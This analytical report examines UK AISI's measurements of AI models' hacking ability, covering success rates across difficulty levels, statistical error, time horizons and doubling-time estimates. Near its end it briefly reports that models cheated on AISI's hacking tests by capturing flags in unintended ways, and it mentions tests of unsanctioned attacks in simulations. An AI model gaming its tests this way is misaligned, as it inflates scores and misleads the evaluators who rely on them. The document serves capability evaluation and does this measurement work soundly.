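The first four figures come from the Trends Report. For late 2024, AISI's chart marks the quarter when models began to average above 20%, so the best model that quarter may have scored somewhat higher. Models had passed 20% on the easier technical non-expert tasks two years earlier, at the end of 2022.

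The last figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and comes from a chart in AISI's post on that model. According to the chart's caption, every model, from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2022 onwards, could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI gave the older models 10 attempts at each task and gave GPT-5 and later models five. Fewer attempts make a score noisier but don't bias it up or down. The scores in the Trends Report probably had the same token limit, since they cover the same four levels and much of the same period.

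People cite both 9% and 10% as the starting point because AISI uses both, for dates a few months apart. In its companion blog post, AISI dropped the "less than" and wrote that models in late 2023 completed these tasks "9% of the time", the version many readers will have seen.

It makes little difference whether a reader uses 9% or 10%. If the test had 25 apprentice tasks, as AISI's July 2026 comparison did, the standard error on a score of 10% could be as large as 6 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the two figures. The test could still distinguish either from 50%, because a gap of 40 points is more than three times the combined standard error of at most about 12 points.

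The multiple by which the success rate rose is less certain than the fact that it rose. Going from 10% to 50% is a fivefold rise, but if the true starting rate was 5%, the rise was tenfold. "From about a tenth to about a half" is therefore a safer description than any multiple.

### What AISI had published before

AISI published its first results in May 2024. It had tested publicly available models in April, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that AISI tested five models and identified them only by colours such as red and purple.

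UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reported that the models could solve simple capture-the-flag challenges aimed at high school students but struggled with university-level ones. This fits the later figure of just over 10% for apprentice-level tasks in early 2024, since those tasks require at least university-level knowledge of security. The models did about as well on AISI's private challenges as on public ones, so they probably hadn't just memorised published solutions.

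Scores by difficulty level became available at the end of 2024, when AISI and the US AI Safety Institute tested two models before release. They reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The table gives the UK institute's results from each test.

| Model | Published | Technical non-expert tasks | Apprentice tasks |
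|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 52% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | November 2024 | 82% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | November 2024 | 90% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | December 2024 | 90% | 46% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 79% | 46% |

These are Pass@10 scores, which measure the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in 10 attempts, so they shouldn't be added to the series above. A model that solved every task on exactly one attempt in 10 would have a Pass@10 score of 100% but an average success rate of 10%. In the American half of the o1 test, which used 40 public challenges from the Cybench collection, o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once but succeeded on 34.5% of its attempts.

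Allowing for this, the two sets of results mostly agree. The upgraded Sonnet came out in October 2024, and a Pass@10 score of 36% or 46% is consistent with an average above 20%.

GPT-4o failed all 14 apprentice tasks on all 10 attempts, which is harder to reconcile with the Trends Report. The report gives a success rate of just over 10% for the best model of early 2024, which was a few months older than GPT-4o. The older model may have come from another company and been better at hacking, or the apprentice tasks may have changed. AISI increased the number of apprentice tasks from 13 or 14 at the end of 2024 to at least 25 by July 2026.

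The o1 report also contradicts itself, giving o1's success rate on the apprentice tasks as 46% in the summary but 36% in the results chapter. The summary is probably right, because there were 13 tasks and six out of 13 is 46%, while no whole number out of 13 comes to 36%. The 36% may be a copying error, since it is also o1's score on the apprentice tasks in one skill, finding vulnerabilities.

### What failure looked like in 2024

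A score of 36% or 46% gives little indication of how close the models came to completing the tasks they failed. For the November report, AISI staff tried to find out by helping the upgraded Sonnet with three tasks. They sometimes added hints to the instructions and sometimes stepped in during an attempt to correct the model or get it unstuck.

One apprentice-level task was to poison a DNS cache, which means corrupting a network's stored list of web addresses so that visitors end up at the wrong machine. Sonnet found all the devices on the network and, once it understood the task, made a correct plan, but it couldn't carry it out, even with help.

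Another task was to log in as an administrator by tampering with a cookie, the small file that a website uses to recognise a visitor. Sonnet sometimes suggested the right weakness, but it failed to write a working exploit even after staff gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code.

The hardest of the three tasks, rated between practitioner and expert, contained three vulnerabilities. Sonnet consistently found two but showed no sign of being able to exploit the one that involved cryptography.

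In all three tasks, the model could roughly plan what to do before it could do it. This may partly explain why scores rose so quickly afterwards. A model with the right plan needs only to get better at writing code and correcting its mistakes, and AI companies were working hard on both. The Decoder reports that AISI has since drawn a similar conclusion and sees hacking ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming.

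According to the two 2024 reports, whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed a level for it, and an AISI security researcher then adjusted the ratings for consistency. A task could have different levels for different skills. For example, one task required the model to escape from a "chroot jail", which confines a program to one part of a computer's file system. AISI rated it apprentice level for exploiting vulnerabilities but non-expert level for working with networks. An "apprentice-level task" may therefore need apprentice-level ability in only one of the skills it tests.

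### The first expert-level completions

At the end of 2024, AISI had only two expert-level tasks. In the November test, all the models failed every task at practitioner level or above. In December, the upgraded Sonnet solved one practitioner-level task, "trading game", which o1 did not solve.

Expert was then the fourth of six levels on AISI's scale, and the top two described the skills of moderately resourced and well-resourced nation states. AISI had no tasks at those two levels and said such tasks were inherently difficult to prepare because these attackers are so sophisticated and spend so much. Completing expert-level tasks therefore doesn't show that a model can match a government's hackers.

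According to AISI's post on Mythos Preview, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. This is consistent with the Trends Report, which dates the first completion to the second quarter of 2025.

The score behind that first completion may have been very low. With eight expert tasks, as in the set AISI uses for historical comparisons, and 10 attempts at each, a single success would give a model an average of 1.25%. The first completion was still worth reporting because it showed that a model could complete a task at that level.

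A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. AISI gave it five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the limit on the apprentice chart. If the first expert-level completion was made with the lower limit, part of the rise since then is due to the higher limit.

But the token budget can't explain the whole rise. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

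### Which expert-level differences are real

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later in April 2026 and published its expert-level score beside those of other recent models. The third column below assumes 21 expert tasks with five attempts each, which is the most likely reading of the percentages. The fourth column shows the largest possible standard error for each score with that many tasks.

| Model | Expert-level score | Successes out of 105 | Standard error, at most |
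|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 | 10 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 | 10 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 | 11 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 | 11 points |

GPT-5.5 succeeded three more times than Mythos Preview out of 105 attempts. The Decoder reports that this gap is within the margin of error, so AISI's test gives no good reason to think either model is better at these tasks. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 differ by only four successes, which is also too small a difference to show that one is better.

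The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is uncertain because it is based on only 21 tasks. Treating the two scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of up to 15 points. This overstates the uncertainty, because both models were tested on the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Comparing the models task by task is fairer.

The 20 extra successes could have come from four tasks that GPT-5.5 always solved and GPT-5.4 always failed, if the two did equally well on the other 17. The standard error on the difference would then be about 9 points, and the lead would be a little over twice that. The real results were probably messier, since AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, and this would increase the standard error. GPT-5.5 is probably better than GPT-5.4 at expert-level tasks, but the size of its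 lead is uncertain.

In the Trends Report and the 2024 tests with the US institute, AISI's error bars extend one standard error above and below the score. If the usual assumptions hold, this range contains the true value about two-thirds of the time. Many scientific charts instead show 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide. The error bars for two models in AISI's charts can therefore fail to overlap even when chance could explain the difference between their scores.

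### Why Mythos Preview has two scores

Mythos Preview scored 73% in AISI's first post about it and 68.6% in the later GPT-5.5 results. With five attempts at each of 21 tasks, 73% would be 77 successes and 68.6% would be 72. The difference of five could come from one task that went from always solved to never solved, or from a few unlucky attempts spread over several tasks.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview is unlikely to explain why the later score is lower, because it was better at hacking. A smaller token budget in the later test could have reduced the score, although AISI was by then using 50 million tokens for its harder tasks.

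Scores can also change when testers make small changes to their software. The US institute ran the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same 40 Cybench tasks in both of its late-2024 tests, with 10 attempts at each task. The model averaged 26.5% in the November report and 29.8% in December's. On one web task, its success rate rose from 70% to 100%, and the three other models that took both tests also improved. All four would rarely improve by chance, so the testers had probably changed something in the scaffold or the task. A shift of four or five points between two reports on the same model isn't surprising, and "about 70%" is a fair summary of Mythos Preview's results.

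### The lower levels stop being useful

Every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks by February 2026, according to The Decoder's account of the GPT-5.5 results. The basic tasks probably include the apprentice tasks. If so, this appears to conflict with the apprentice chart, which shows Mythos Preview above 85% but below 100% in April.

The low token limit on the apprentice chart probably explains the difference. "Fully solved" could also mean that a model has solved each task at least once, which is easier than solving each one every time. In either case, the 85% doesn't show that the model lacks the skill for the other 15%.

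GPT-5.5 scored 99% on practitioner tasks, so the best models have nearly reached the maximum score at that level too. If the expert level has 21 of the suite's 95 tasks, the other 74 no longer distinguish between the best models, at least with a large token budget. AISI wrote in May 2026 that some of the latest models were at the limit of what the suite can measure.

Without the token cap, GPT-5.5 solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. It still failed almost 30% of its attempts at expert tasks, so most or all of those failures must have come on shorter tasks. Something other than length makes the unsolved tasks hard, perhaps a trick or a piece of rare knowledge that the model doesn't have. Those few tasks are a better guide than the average success rate to what the best models of spring 2026 couldn't do.

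### Models released after May 2026

UK AISI does not appear to have published a newer table of expert-level scores. The index of its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, listed no post up to 26 October 2026 that announced such scores for a closed model released after May. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but its September post on that model covers unsanctioned attacks in simulations, not success rates on the narrow cyber suite.

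AISI has also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February at all four difficulty levels. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The token limit was again 2.5 million. Neither open model raised the highest score, but scores that only closed models could reach early in the year were available to anyone a few months later.

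AISI worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that July to test a third open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, instead of the four levels. In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

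Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The test gives credit for each step up to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that last step, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. ExploitBench therefore leaves more room for improvement than AISI's practitioner tasks do, and its flaws are in software that people use.

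AISI's blog index also lists a July 2026 post reporting that models cheated in all of its hacking tests. A program that only checks whether the flag is correct will record a success even if the model got the flag in a way the task's designer didn't intend, so some recent scores may overstate how well the models can do the intended work. The problem is probably worse for more capable models, which are better at finding shortcuts.

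### Why percentages are a poor measure of speed

The success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and by at least another 35 by April 2026. These gains are an imperfect measure of the pace of progress, because a success rate must stay between 0% and 100% and so moves slowly near either end, even if models are improving steadily.

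One way to see this is to convert success rates into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, and a success rate of 90% means odds of 9. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical task become nine times better with each generation:

| Generation | Odds | Success rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 1.2% | – |
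| 2 | 0.11 | 10% | 8.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 40 |
| 4 | 9 | 90% | 40 |
| 5 | 81 | 98.8% | 8.8 |

The improvement is the same each time, but someone who looked only at the percentages would see slow progress, then fast progress, then a stall. The early figures of 9% and 10% may also understate real improvement, as may any score near 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on practitioner tasks, so its successors can score at most one point higher, however much better they are.

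In their Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI partly avoid this problem by combining results from several tests into a single scale, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Each generation in the table would gain about 380 points on such a scale. The scale still doesn't help with tasks that a model always solves or always fails, because the odds are then infinite or zero. Those results show only that the model's ability is above or below the range the tasks can measure.

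The mix of tasks also affects how quickly a success rate rises. For example, a model taking a 20-task test might become able to do slightly harder tasks each month. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, its score might rise by five points a month. If 15 of them are about equally hard, its score will stay low for months, jump by 75 points when the model reaches that difficulty, and then level off. The model improves at the same rate in both cases, and the jump is due to the choice of tasks.

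AISI's four levels reduce this problem by separating easy tasks from hard ones, but they don't remove it. Tasks within a level still differ in difficulty, and AISI has changed the number of tasks over time. A rise from 50% to 70% on one set of tasks also can't be compared with the same rise on another. The percentages are good evidence of which models are ahead and which kinds of task they can do. To measure how fast models are improving, AISI uses the time each task would take a person. This scale isn't capped at 100%, but it also depends on having tasks that the best models still fail.

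## Estimating how long a task a model can complete

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it has a stated chance of completing, such as 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure at METR for software work, and AISI applies their method to its narrow cyber suite. The calculation has four steps:

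1. Give each task a human time, ideally by timing skilled people.
2. Run the model on each task several times and record every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, or 80%.

The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so each doubling is an equal step, whether from 5 minutes to 10 minutes or from 5 hours to 10 hours. METR's tasks take people between one second and 30 hours, and on a linear scale nearly all the short ones would be crowded together at one end.

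### The formula and an example

The curve in the third step is a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The model's 50% horizon is h, and its slope is b, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

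A program tries different values of h and b and keeps the pair that makes the recorded successes and failures most probable. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so 16 versions of one puzzle count as much as four unrelated tasks.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a slope of 0.693 for each doubling of length. Both numbers are illustrative. The slope is convenient because e^(−0.693) is one half, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles:

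| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 8 | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 0.5 | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 0.25 | 20% |

An 80% chance means odds of 4, which this model has at 16 minutes. For any slope, the rule is:

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.386 / b)

The 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. With b at 0.693, the exponent is 2, and 64 / 4 = 16.

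The 16 minutes matches the 80% horizon that AISI published in May 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working out the 50% horizon from the 80% horizon also requires the slope. A model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would have a 50% horizon of 32 minutes if the slope were 1.386, but 128 minutes if it were 0.462.

### Comparing the 50% and 80% thresholds

AISI's best-known time horizons use different success thresholds. The Trends Report uses 50%, and by that standard the best models could complete tasks of over an hour by mid-2025. The May 2026 post mostly uses 80%. A single model could easily have a horizon of over an hour at 50% and 16 minutes at 80%, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon does not mean that models had got worse. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

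The choice of threshold need not affect the growth rate. If all models have the same slope, the divisor in the rule above is the same for all of them. With a slope of 0.693, three successive models might have these horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First | 64 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Second | 128 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Third | 256 minutes | 64 minutes |

Both columns double at each step, so they have the same doubling time. This would not hold if the slope changed. With a slope of 1.386, the second model's 80% horizon would be 64 minutes instead of 32, so the 80% column would have doubled twice while the 50% column doubled once.

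The 50% and 80% thresholds have given similar doubling times. Kwa and colleagues found 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, and AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months for both. METR (2026) later tested how well several kinds of curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Logistic curves with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that the differences between models' slopes are mostly noise.

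The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers. Results on easy tasks can therefore change the 50% horizon, even if they are barely relevant to it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take people under 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A logistic curve makes failures on very easy tasks extremely improbable unless it is shallow. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted better, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

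A different curve also gives somewhat different horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent may have a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. For a model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, the two curves compare as follows:

| Chance of success | Logistic curve, slope 0.693 | Constant failure rate |
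|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 39 seconds | 56 seconds |

The curves differ much more for tasks longer than the 50% horizon. On a 12-hour task, the logistic curve gives this model about a 1 in 12 chance of success, while Ord's gives it about 1 in 2,400. Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, though he didn't compare them formally. His curve also makes each horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so all of them double at the same rate.

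### What a 16-minute horizon means

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks that resemble those in the narrow cyber suite, with the model run in AISI's set-up under its low token cap.

The 16 minutes is not how long the model runs. GPT-5.5, for example, solved the 12-hour Rust task in about ten minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, corrects this common misreading in its FAQ.

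The horizon describes an average, so it doesn't mean that the model has an 80% chance on every 16-minute task. Some tasks of that length are much harder for a model than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. When a model tried the same task several times, the attempts all had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if success depended only on the model and the task's length. So with ten 16-minute tasks, a model is more likely to solve about eight of them nearly every time than to have an 80% chance on each, and the horizon can't be used to tell which eight.

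The horizon also applies to only one kind of work. In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Estimates of a single model's horizon are imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To calculate such intervals, researchers repeatedly draw a random sample of tasks from the suite, allowing repeats, and fit the curve again to each sample. AISI does this 1,000 times for each model.

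### Where the human times come from

AISI has timed experts on over a third of its tasks, which would be at least 32 in a suite of 95. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates of how long the work would take. Only six tasks are eight hours or longer, with the longest at 12 hours, and AISI has few measured times for those six. The Trends Report mentions only estimates in the caption to its time-horizon chart, so the human times behind that chart may differ from those AISI used in 2026.

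Measuring how long people take to complete a task is expensive, and other hacking tests also lack measured times for many of their tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how models perform without written reasoning, uses a set of 127 short hacking tasks. Only 36 have measured times, which came from a study with 10 security professionals. METR has measured times for a larger share, about 70% of its software tasks.

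AISI's post doesn't give the number of experts per task or explain how it treated failed attempts. METR's choices show why these details matter. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same working environment as the agents, and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. For one large group of tasks, it collected about 460 attempts and used only the 286 that succeeded.

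Leaving out failed attempts makes some tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish a task in four hours and three others give up after eight, the recorded time is four hours. METR left out failed attempts because people often gave up out of boredom or because they expected to earn more on another task. But on many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so the recorded times for those tasks may be too low.

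METR combines the times from successful human attempts with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one expert takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. Ordinary averages would make METR's human times about 25% longer overall.

Who does the task makes a larger difference. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of a piece of METR's software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, and in one case took 81 minutes to do what took a maintainer five. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

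The choice of people also affects horizon estimates for hacking. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) estimated a 50% horizon from a public hacking contest in which 3,994 human teams solved at least one challenge. It used the times of the top 1% of teams. Slower teams' times would have produced a longer horizon from the same AI results. Everyone who attempts one of AISI's tasks is new to the target, like METR's contractors. An attacker who has studied a network for weeks is more like a maintainer, and might do AISI's "16-minute" work in much less time.

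A further problem with short tasks is the time people spend reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that this took between a quarter and three-quarters of people's time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. If AISI's experts were similar, they spent several of the 16 minutes on this rather than on hacking.

### How errors in human time change the horizon

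If the times given for humans to complete the tasks are all twice what they should be, every model's time horizon is also twice what it should be. Correcting them would cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 16 minutes to eight, but the doubling time would stay the same because every model's horizon would shrink by the same factor.

Random errors in the recorded task lengths flatten the curve, so the success rate seems to fall more slowly with length than it really does. If some tasks recorded as 16 minutes and others recorded as four hours all really take an hour, the model will fail more of the first group and solve more of the second than it would if the recorded times were right. The flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length, which makes the 80% horizon too short.

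Errors in timing or estimating a task's length can be large. On METR's software tasks, 80% of individual timed attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Timing several people reduces the error; by METR's figures, the geometric mean of three people's times would usually be within a factor of 1.8.

METR roughly estimated that without noise in the human times, its 80% horizons would be about 20% longer and the best models' 50% horizons about 30% shorter. The 50% horizons come out too long because the longest times in a noisy set are usually overestimates. METR couldn't rule out corrections as small as zero or as large as 50% for the 80% horizons and 60% for the 50% horizons. AISI estimates a larger share of its human times than METR does, so its horizons could be noisier. Resampling the tasks at random doesn't capture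 this noise, because each task keeps its recorded time even if that time is wrong.

Errors that differ between short and long tasks are worse, because they change the estimated growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found an example in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs that annotators had sorted by estimated repair time. When METR timed people on four bugs marked as taking under 15 minutes, the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The estimates were about right for two bugs marked as taking one to four hours.

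The short tasks therefore took longer than labelled, so early models that could solve only those tasks were assigned time horizons that were too short. This exaggerated the progress of later models. The doubling time on this test was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024, and Kwa and colleagues think the labelling errors explain part of the difference.

AISI's suite could have the same fault, or the opposite one. If experts underestimate how long the short tasks take, or overestimate the long ones, AISI's doubling time will be too short. The six longest tasks are the biggest concern, because they have few measured times and strongly affect the horizons of the newest models.

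### Whether 50% is too low a bar

A person who failed half of their assignments would soon lose their job, and METR agrees that a model's 50% time horizon doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to it. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

A horizon at 98% or 99% is much harder to measure than one at 50%. In the worked example, raising the required success rate from 98% to 99% halves the horizon from 78 seconds to 39. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. AISI has 95 tasks across all lengths. Halving the task length from the 50% horizon raises the success rate to 67%, a change that is easier to detect with a small suite. Ord notes that METR chose 50% because it is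 the easiest level to estimate robustly.

AISI's move to an 80% success threshold is a reasonable compromise. Even a 50% threshold is less of a weakness for hacking than for bookkeeping, because an attacker can often try again.

### How well human time predicts difficulty

The time a task takes humans is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for models, but the relationship is fairly strong on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in models' average success rate.

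Other features of a task besides its length also affect whether a model succeeds. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 "messy" features, such as a limited resource or an environment that changes while the agent works. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points below what the task's length would predict. On another set of software jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's pay and a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

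The link between a task's length and its difficulty can also be strong overall but weak in places. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both increases are tenfold. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls within this flat stretch. If AISI's hacking tasks have a similar stretch, small improvements would have moved models through it quickly, and the growth in their horizons would overstate how much they improved.

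Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute METR's overall trend. They estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons from the shared-slope curve. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are doubtful.

*how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a time horizon may add little information beyond a plain success rate. It also notes that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to unrealistic tasks and to a small, biased sample of people.

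The LessWrong post is right that a horizon contains no new information about the model, since it comes from the same successes and failures as the success rate. But it adds information about the tasks, namely how long they take humans. If the testers add harder tasks, the success rate will fall, but the horizon should stay about the same as long as the human times for the new tasks are accurate.

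### Why AISI uses the measure

AISI gives two reasons for using time horizons despite these problems. Time horizons let AISI track a trend in how much models can do on their own, and AISI considers the time people take more objective than other measures of difficulty. The four difficulty levels, for example, depend on someone's judgement of how much experience a task requires. Timing people removes much of that judgement, but only for the tasks on which AISI has timed them.

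The method is also better suited to comparing models than to describing any one of them. If the long tasks in a suite are unusually easy for AI, the method will overestimate every model's horizon, but the ratios between horizons will be less affected. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon.

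## Calculating how fast that length doubles

To find out how fast time horizons are growing, AISI plots the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. With only two models, the doubling time is simple to calculate:

doubling time = months between the models / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

If the horizon grows from 10 minutes to 40 minutes in a year, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months.

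With more models, the points rarely lie exactly on one curve. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the usual approach is to plot the horizons on that scale and fit the line closest to all the points. Suppose four models come out five months apart, with horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 32 minutes. The horizon doubles every five months across the first three models, then quadruples in the next five months. The best-fitting line gives a doubling time of 3.8 months for the whole series.

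### The eight-month estimate

AISI published its first estimate in November 2025 and included it in the Trends Report a month later. AISI reported that the best models' 50% horizon had grown from under 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, with a doubling time of roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound".

The eight-month doubling time is consistent with AISI's endpoints, though they can't confirm it. Early 2023 to mid-2025 is about 28 months. Growth from 10 minutes to 60 over that time would mean a doubling time of 10.8 months. The horizon started below 10 minutes and ended above 60, so it must have doubled faster than that. Starting from 5 minutes instead of 10 gives 7.8 months. A doubling time of eight months requires an elevenfold rise, for example from 5.5 minutes to just over an hour.

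An upper bound on the doubling time sets a minimum rate of growth. If the doubling time is at most eight months, the horizon grows at least 2.8-fold a year, and if the true figure is six months, it grows fourfold. "Upper bound" is easy to misread as meaning that AISI thought growth might be slower than the eight-month figure implies.

The Trends Report doesn't explain why AISI considers eight months an upper bound, but its other caveats suggest two possible reasons. A low token budget holds back newer models more than older ones, and AISI plotted some early models using scores from later versions, which were probably better. Both would make the fitted line too flat and the estimated doubling time too long.

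Official summaries soon omitted the condition. The UK government wrote in its list of findings that the length of "some cyber tasks" was roughly doubling every eight months, but didn't mention an upper bound.

### The revision to 4.7 months

In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It started from late 2024 because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came out then. The November estimate had been eight months at both the 50% and 80% thresholds, so the change from 50% to 80% doesn't explain the shorter doubling time.

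A doubling time converts to yearly growth as follows:

yearly growth = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |

A one-hour horizon would therefore reach eight hours after two years at the slower rate and 34 hours at the faster one.

AISI published the 4.7-month figure only in May 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covered it on 14 May. At that rate, the horizon would have grown to more than one and a half times its February length by then. Anyone who used the eight-month figure that spring was relying on an estimate AISI had already replaced.

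According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, the UK government assesses that capabilities are doubling every four months. That would be eightfold growth a year, compared with 5.9-fold at AISI's published rate. AISI's rate also measures growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete at a stated success rate, not in capabilities generally.

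AISI published only one new doubling time, although The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes two upward revisions of its estimates in a few months. AISI then reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends, but it didn't calculate a third rate from them.

### New models or a new starting date

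Between its estimates of eight months and 4.7 months, AISI added models that had come out since the autumn and left out those from before late 2024. The fall therefore doesn't by itself show that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter.

The eight-month and 4.7-month estimates could both be right about the same models if the eight-month figure averages a slow period and a fast one. At eight months per doubling, the length would have doubled 3.5 times in the 28 months from early 2023 to mid-2025. If the pace rose to one doubling every 4.7 months in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, about 2.1 of those doublings would fall in the last 10 months. That would leave 1.4 for the first 18 months, or roughly one every 13 months.

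If AISI had kept the old starting date and extended the series to February 2026, seven more months at the faster pace would have added 1.5 doublings. That would make 5.0 doublings in 35 months, or one every 7.0 months. On these assumptions, the new models account for about one month of the reduction and the new starting date for the rest. For the new models alone to bring the average down to 4.7 months, horizons would have had to double every 1.8 months after mid-2025.

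This calculation treats the growth as two straight lines and ignores the difference between the 50% and 80% thresholds, so the exact split is uncertain. It still suggests that the acceleration began about a year before AISI published its first estimate. The new models also mattered somewhat, since AISI later described rapid advances in hacking up to February 2026.

Late 2024 is a reasonable starting point because reasoning models were a known change in how companies built their systems, which gave AISI a reason for the date that didn't depend on its hacking scores. The pace of 2023 is also of little use for predicting the next few months.

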